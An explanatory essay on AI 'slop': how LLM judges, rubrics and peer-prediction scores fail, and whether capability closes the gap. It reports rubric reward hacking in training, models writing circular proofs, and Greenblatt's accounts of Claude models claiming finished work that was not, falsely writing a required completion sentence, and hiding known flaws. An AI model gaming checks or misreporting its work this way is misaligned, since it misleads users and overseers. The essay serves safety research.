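If a judge could predict outcomes from a plan, nobody would have to wait for the results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell sound research plans from flawed ones. This requires the judge to find flaws in real work, whereas Ji and colleagues had mostly tested whether judges could ignore changes in style.

The researchers selected submissions to the ICLR conference from 2022 to 2026 whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness. They removed the results, leaving 1,099 plans. Reviewers had considered 641 of these sound and 458 unsound. Twelve models judged the plans with an ordinary prompt and again with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong.

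| Judge | Unsound plans rejected, ordinary prompt | Sound plans approved, ordinary prompt | Unsound plans rejected, strict prompt | Sound plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 99.4% | 39.3% | 76.1% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound plans. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then rejected most of the sound plans too. The average of their success rates on sound and unsound plans barely changed, from 58.9% with the ordinary prompt to 58.2% with the strict one, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more plans rather than judge them better, though Claude Opus 4.6 did improve.

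The reviewers had seen the results, which might have affected their labels. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results, with one researcher per plan. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound.

The study's percentages imply that the researchers' own judgments matched the reviewers' labels on 260 of the 327 plans. They rejected 92% of the plans labelled unsound and approved 58% of those labelled sound, an average of 75%. On the same plans with the ordinary prompt, the models averaged 59%, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%. The researchers still rejected many plans that had led to sound papers, perhaps because part of what made a paper sound was not visible in its plan.

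The models can recognise gross flaws. When the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released may catch subtler flaws.

The test takes little effort to run because conference reviewers had already done the most laborious part. Both success rates matter, since a judge can avoid false approvals by rejecting everything. If developers used such a judge to train a model that writes research plans, the model would probably learn to avoid obvious mismatches, which would be an improvement. After that, it could raise its reward by making subtler flaws harder for the judge to detect.

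### Grading against a list

A *rubric* divides a grade into weighted criteria. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. A rubric for the rice question might give three points for a time limit, three for prompt refrigeration, two for saying that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin, and two for avoiding false reassurance. The plain answer gets ten out of ten, and the polished one should get zero. But an answer that gives all three facts, pads them with four paragraphs about kitchen hygiene, and ends by telling readers to trust their nose still gets eight.

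A lenient judge can make this worse. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "Vacuous Credit", where a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing. The polished answer about rice could earn points this way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. They then had three leading models check the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit.

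On medical questions, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or covered the right topic without giving the specific fact.

The stronger judge didn't fix the mismatch between rubric scores and overall quality. The three leading models chose the trained model's medical answer on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

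This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% went to correctness or to leaving something out. It's easier to list the facts a good answer should include than all the ways an answer could go wrong. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

This is one of the clearest examples of a model scoring higher on a detailed measure of content while its answers apparently get worse. But other models rather than doctors judged the answers worse, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. They also didn't test whether giving more weight to errors would have prevented the decline.

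The rubrics had about 26 criteria per question, so experts would need a long time to write them by hand, and a strong judge adds to the cost. Proposed repairs include *RubricArmor* (2026), which fixes defects in a rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* also tracks gaming by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from another family of models. That comparison can expose a lenient judge, but if both judges use the same rubric, it can't reveal criteria missing from that rubric.

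### Comparing texts about the same source

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer or can write a good rubric. *Peer prediction*, as *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) explains, rewards a report for how well it predicts someone else's report on the same thing. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, apply a version of this to AI text. They show a model two texts, such as two summaries, and ask whether both come from the same source. The score is

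share of true pairs recognised − share of mismatched pairs wrongly accepted

If the model labels 90% of the true pairs and 20% of the mismatched ones as matches, the score is 0.7. A summary vague enough to fit any article scores near zero, because the model matches it to the wrong articles about as often as to the right one.

The method partly prevents polish from raising a summary's score. Rewriting a summary without going back to the source can lose information about the source but can't add any, so with a perfect judge, rewriting alone couldn't raise the score. Real judges are imperfect, and disguises such as padding and inserted patterns did raise the scores a little.

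Robertson and Koyejo tested whether the method scores pairs of faithful texts higher than pairs in which one text is misleading or careless. It did so 70% to 77% of the time for translations and summaries, but only 54% for reviews of scientific papers. On summaries of Reddit posts, its accuracy stayed above 70% after each disguise, while the same model got 54% to 67% when asked to judge quality with the source in view.

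The detailed scores are less impressive. For news articles, the quality judge without the source gave human-written summaries an average of 0.12 and summaries with invented conspiracy theories 0.78. The new method scored the human summaries only slightly higher than the conspiratorial ones, at 0.64 and 0.62. A conspiratorial summary still names the right people and places, so a judge can easily match it to its source. For scientific papers, the new method gave careless AI reviews 0.89, faithful AI reviews 0.90 and human reviews 0.82.

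The score therefore measures shared information, not truth. Two models that make the same error will raise each other's scores, and a correct answer that no other model gives may score poorly. The method needs no answer key, but it requires many comparisons. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. The original study used 30 ways of writing each text and needed 870 comparisons per source.

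Robertson and Koyejo didn't test a model that adds as much detail from the source as it can to maximise the overlap, whether or not the detail helps the reader. Training a model on this score would strongly reward that behaviour. When summarising a food-safety leaflet, the model could copy every temperature, date and product name, and the reader would have to search for the sentence about rice.

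## Whether more capable models close the gap

On the ability view, most empty text comes from models that lack the knowledge or skill to answer well, so more capable models should write less of it. For example, a model that has never learned how long cooked rice keeps can't tell anyone, whatever its graders reward. It can only admit that it doesn't know or write something that sounds like an answer.

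### Why slop might just mean weakness

The best argument that more capable models close the gap comes from long projects that have to produce a result, such as a program that runs. Steps without substance don't add up to a working program, so if a model keeps completing ambitious projects, most of its steps must have had substance. On this argument, being more capable means nearly the same thing as producing less slop.

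A defender of the view can also dismiss the idea that models contain more knowledge than their answers show, because knowledge that never reaches the answers makes no difference to the user. Suppose a model was trained on text about bacterial spores but answers every question about rice with a sentence on good kitchen practice. It is still a weak assistant for someone with a pan of rice.

If the ability view is right, each generation of models should narrow the gap on every kind of task, even if developers keep grading answers the same way. If training for approval is the main cause, the gap should close quickly where grades are reliable and slowly, or not at all, where graders can't tell good work from bad. Much of the evidence fits both predictions. In the corrected run of the reading experiment, for example, accuracy rose after the model and its grader both received the full story.

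### Proofs that assumed their conclusion

The best-known argument about this began in February 2025 with *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025), which described trying to use language models for mathematical research on AI safety. When Demski explained a problem and asked for a solution, he got plausible-looking proofs in which one step assumed what the proof was supposed to show. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. He accepted that the models were improving in a broad sense, but thought they still very strongly preferred "convincingness over correctness" when the two conflict.

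He also gave a reason to doubt that weakness alone was to blame. Most proofs in a model's training text consist of valid steps, so a model that had learned to write such steps but couldn't solve the problem should write mostly valid steps, make a few accidental mistakes, and fail to reach the conclusion. Demski's models instead reached the conclusion by cheating along the way. He suggested several explanations without choosing between them. One possibility is that graders reward finished proofs. Another is next-word prediction, because nearly every published proof reaches its conclusion and a model that imitates proofs will learn to do the same.

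Demski feared models that could speed up AI development while giving bad advice about safety. A commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is almost the same thing as an AI that doesn't work very well, and asked why such a model's ideas for improving AI wouldn't also sound good and then fail. The commenter added that even if the model had better knowledge than its answers showed, people should still call it mediocre, because that is how it would perform.

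Demski answered that feedback fixes only the problems developers can test for. Developers can quickly measure the immediate effect of a proposed improvement and discard it if it fails, so bad ideas of this kind do little harm. They can also train models on those measurements, which should make the models less sloppy about short-term effects. Long-term effects are much harder to check. An idea that seems to work at first may cause trouble later, and neither the developers nor the training would have caught it.

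Demski had watched a developer try a tool that builds a whole application from a prompt. The first few results seemed like magic, but over the next few hours the developer grew less excited and concluded that the tool worked well mainly on the simple examples people try first. Demski expected later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, without becoming reliable on unfamiliar problems.

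To quantify his worry, suppose a reader accepts every right answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss.

| | Answers that are right | Errors the reader catches | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 80% | 17% |
| Newer, more convincing model | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Later model, equally convincing | 90% | 40% | 6% |

The second model is clearly more capable than the first, yet the answers its readers accept are slightly less reliable. The third model is right often enough to make up for its errors being harder to spot. So a model can become more misleading as it becomes more capable, but only while the difficulty of catching its errors grows faster than their frequency falls.

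The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that any AI worth calling superintelligent would have to reason well about unfamiliar problems, so progress in AI will remove the sloppiness sooner or later. Demski was more concerned with the period before that. He pictured a model's abilities as a plateau that ends in cliffs, with excellent work on everything people can easily test and a sudden drop just beyond. People who have seen only the excellent work will trust the model on problems it handles badly. The two positions are compatible, since progress may eventually remove the sloppiness and people may still make this mistake in the meantime.

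### What a proof checker changes

Demski's post included a remedy for bad proofs. A colleague had predicted that a coming model's proofs would contain flaws so subtle that only a team of mathematicians could find them. Demski replied that he could ask the model for a computer-checkable version, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one.

By late 2026 AI systems were doing this for some of the hardest open problems. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The result concerns two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number. Both multiply together one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and add up the products for every such choice (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). The *determinant* puts a minus sign on half of the products before adding,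 while the *permanent* adds them all as they are. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for the determinant that avoids writing them all out. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because with ordinary numbers, the count of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's version as a 70-page paper credited solely to Claude and about 73,000 lines written for Lean, a proof checker.

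Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, stated assumptions and results already proved. A model asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even might write a fluent but bad proof: "Since a + b is clearly divisible by 2, we can write it as 2q, so the sum is even." This assumes the conclusion in its first clause, as Demski's proofs did at greater length. In Lean, the model can't just write "clearly" and has to show where q comes from. Because a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, q is m + n, and Lean can confirm that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The model could add the conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, but then anyone reading the theorem would see that it was trivial.

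A checker also makes it safe to try many times. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempts at a proof and one is correct. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs will pass about 50 of them along with the correct one, so an accepted proof has about a 2% chance of being correct. Lean passes only the correct one. Lean corresponds to a grader who gives surface appeal no weight in the earlier model of choosing among drafts, so training a model on Lean's results doesn't reward it for sounding right.

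But a checker only confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. Someone still has to check that this is the theorem that was announced. In October 2026 both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving a certain kind of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with its size. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one announced. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed version. Comparing the statements is far less work than checking every step, but the reader can still make mistakes.

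Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving either, and it would accept a million facts about sums of even numbers. People who know the field still have to judge what VP ≠ VNP is good for. Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge sees the work as a powerful tool for studying the difficulty of problems, though researchers still have to find out how widely it applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks settling the more famous question of P versus NP will take new methods.

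A valid proof also doesn't have to be readable. A model could write 73,000 lines that pass Lean's check but that no mathematician learns anything from, and removing every explanatory comment wouldn't change the result. The 70-page paper is for human readers, and Anthropic's researchers helped improve its presentation.

These proofs strongly support the ability view. The models that wrote them can do original mathematics at the highest level, and the results aren't slop. But the grading changed along with the models, because a proof checker can reward valid reasoning in a way that a hurried rater can't. Looking at what capable models do when nothing can check their work helps separate the two explanations.

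### Unfinished work that looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, April 2026) describes this in detail, drawing mostly on Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models much stronger than the ones Demski had used. Greenblatt found that they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. His overall impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself.

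In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan and then added new versions of most of the functions. But the program kept using the old versions, so users still couldn't interrupt it. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the restructuring, it replied that it hadn't.

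He tried to prevent this by having the model go through a checklist before stopping. He also set up the software so that the model could stop only by writing a sentence along the lines of "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist." Sometimes the model wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, since the sentence stopped being a reliable sign of completion once the model had to write it to stop.

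Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They helped, but the write-ups often led them to overrate the work. They occasionally missed a kind of cheating he had specifically told them to look for. Their ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated got less done but looked better. He estimates that using prompts and reviewers designed for the specific problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

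He calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that across many kinds of task the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly to the detriment of other goals. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, along with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the model has a secret plan or intends to sabotage anything.

Greenblatt thinks the likely cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. Suppose a task has five parts worth 20 points each, and the model can't do the last one. If it reports this, it loses 20 points. If it leaves the part out and writes a confident summary, and the grader notices the omission only 30% of the time, it loses six points on average. Training on such grades would teach the model to skip the part without reporting it. Greenblatt can't see Anthropic's training, so this is a guess, but it fits his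 observation that the missing parts tended to be ones where the model was likely to fail and a program couldn't easily check the result.

The strongest evidence that the gap isn't purely a matter of ability is how the models responded to direct questions. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. In another case, he had models build a set of multi-step questions, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some examples, the model presented them neatly without mentioning the flaw. It was able to recognise the flaw, though, because it pointed it out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

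This doesn't fully rule out weakness, because knowing when to look for a problem is itself a skill. A model may be able to spot a flaw when asked but still be bad at checking unprompted. Greenblatt acknowledges that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem comes from misdirected effort and how much from lack of ability.

A commenter who runs an AI security company said its AI scanner has a related fault. When the scanner finds no real weakness in a customer's code, it tends to report something anyway. It might warn that a page loads a script from Google Analytics, and that anyone who broke into Google Analytics could reach the customer's users. The warning is true and clearly worded, but it applies to a vast number of websites and gives the customer nothing to fix.

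Greenblatt's account has no counts or controlled comparisons, and he uses the models unusually, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see these problems less often. His own work also changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes it hard to compare that model with its predecessor. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often, mostly, he thinks, because its context window was five times as long. It also cheated more, perhaps because he had begun to give it harder tasks.

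Other people's reactions lend his account some support. One commenter, who works at an AI lab and tends to describe current models as fairly well aligned, had seen the same behaviour but had thought it was rarer. They stressed that it comes from simple habits and that the models generally admit their mistakes when asked, which makes it less frightening than deliberate deception. Another user reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then attributed the failed test to an older fault, almost always without checking.

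### Forecasts and what has happened since

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as close to the limit of future models' abilities as his were to the limit of Opus 4.6's, so handling his old tasks wouldn't be enough. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree, no program can help check the answer, and judging an answer is barely easier than writing one.

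The year isn't over, but there are signs of improvement. One commenter found that Opus 4.7, which came out a few days after the post, was better at completing the tasks it started. The report Cawley covered also supports the forecast, since it found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But cheating is only part of what Greenblatt described, and a model that doesn't cheat can still oversell its work.

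Most of the late-2026 evidence measures models' ability, not how much they oversell their work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those who used Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The improvement is real because the researchers could time the program. But a write-up couldn't make the program run faster, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 exaggerates less.

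METR's tests of unreleased models show a similar split. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and found that it could solve some software tasks that had been too hard for every public model METR had tried. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In a later evaluation of Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, METR (2026) described a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1, specifically "on verifiable tasks".

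But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November study for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. One task was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, with Opus 5.5 among those reaching the higher level. METR's staff still didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

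Moving from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year is fast progress, which the simplest form of the approval view wouldn't predict. But experts scored the designs by judgement, so some of the gain could come from better presentation. Only an outcome-based measure, such as running the tests to see what they reveal, would separate that from better design. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

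Todd (2026) makes the strongest recent case for the ability view in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest.

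Some of Todd's evidence is weak for this purpose, because sales of AI-written books and readers' votes on creative writing measure approval, which polish can win. Todd also cites better evidence. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. In another test, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match in the first half of 2028. A model can't do well on this test by writing smoothly, because it has to judge other people's arguments, but it could still oversell the arguments it writes itself.

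These results fit a version of the ability view in which models just take longer to get good at hard-to-check work. They also fit Demski's plateau, as long as its edge keeps moving outward. The gap hasn't closed yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

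### Convincing mistakes in alignment research

Demski and Greenblatt care about this mainly because of *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers hope to use AI for much of this research, where a convincing wrong answer could be very dangerous.

Demski's post builds on a scenario by John Wentworth. An AI lab asks its best model how to keep a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, under control. The model, which isn't plotting against anyone, writes a persuasive plan that doesn't work. Nobody can safely check the plan, since testing it would mean building the superintelligence first. The lab believes it has solved the problem, builds the superintelligence, and discovers the mistake too late.

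Greenblatt adds that the same fault does more harm to safety research than to research that makes AI more powerful. A developer who wants a faster or more accurate model can usually measure whether a change worked, but much of safety research is argument about systems that don't exist yet. If models are reliable only where someone can measure the result, they'll help more with making AI powerful than with making it safe. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix the faults their customers notice, but Greenblatt doubts this will be enough to fix the ones customers can't see.

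*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures one part of the problem, the ability to tell a good safety research proposal from a weaker one. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers' preferences were especially clear. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's figure is about 10 percentage points, so it may have been doing little better than guessing. The human figure is also well short of 100%, even on these clearer cases, so developers who wanted to train a model on such judgements would be starting from an unreliable measure.

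The commenter who had objected to Demski's account of slop thought the focus on convincing errors was misplaced. AI systems might fail to solve the alignment problem by writing a persuasive wrong answer, admitting that they don't know, or deliberately holding back. In the commenter's view, the problem remains unsolved in each case, and people will build a superintelligence anyway. The commenter added that some people have already wrongly convinced themselves, without help from AI, that they have solved the problem.

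This argument is right if developers will continue regardless of what their models output, and Demski agreed that his own position depends partly on whether they will. If the leading labs are so confident that a warning from their own AI wouldn't stop them, an honest "I don't know" is worth little. But if a clear admission of failure would lead even one of them to delay, a convincing wrong answer is worse, because it removes the reason to wait. Several commenters pointed out that making models less sloppy would also help developers build powerful AI sooner. Demski accepts this drawback because he assumes the labs are moving quickly in any case.

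Wei Dai, another commenter on Greenblatt's post, thinks a lack of ability could be the more dangerous problem. Users can see models overselling their work, even on fairly easy tasks, so developers have the evidence and the incentive to correct it. Suppose they succeed, and models try their best and report honestly but still can't reliably solve the hardest alignment problems. Their flawed solutions would then look good to people and to the models themselves. Greenblatt could often find unfinished work by asking the model whether it had finished, but a mistaken model would answer yes.
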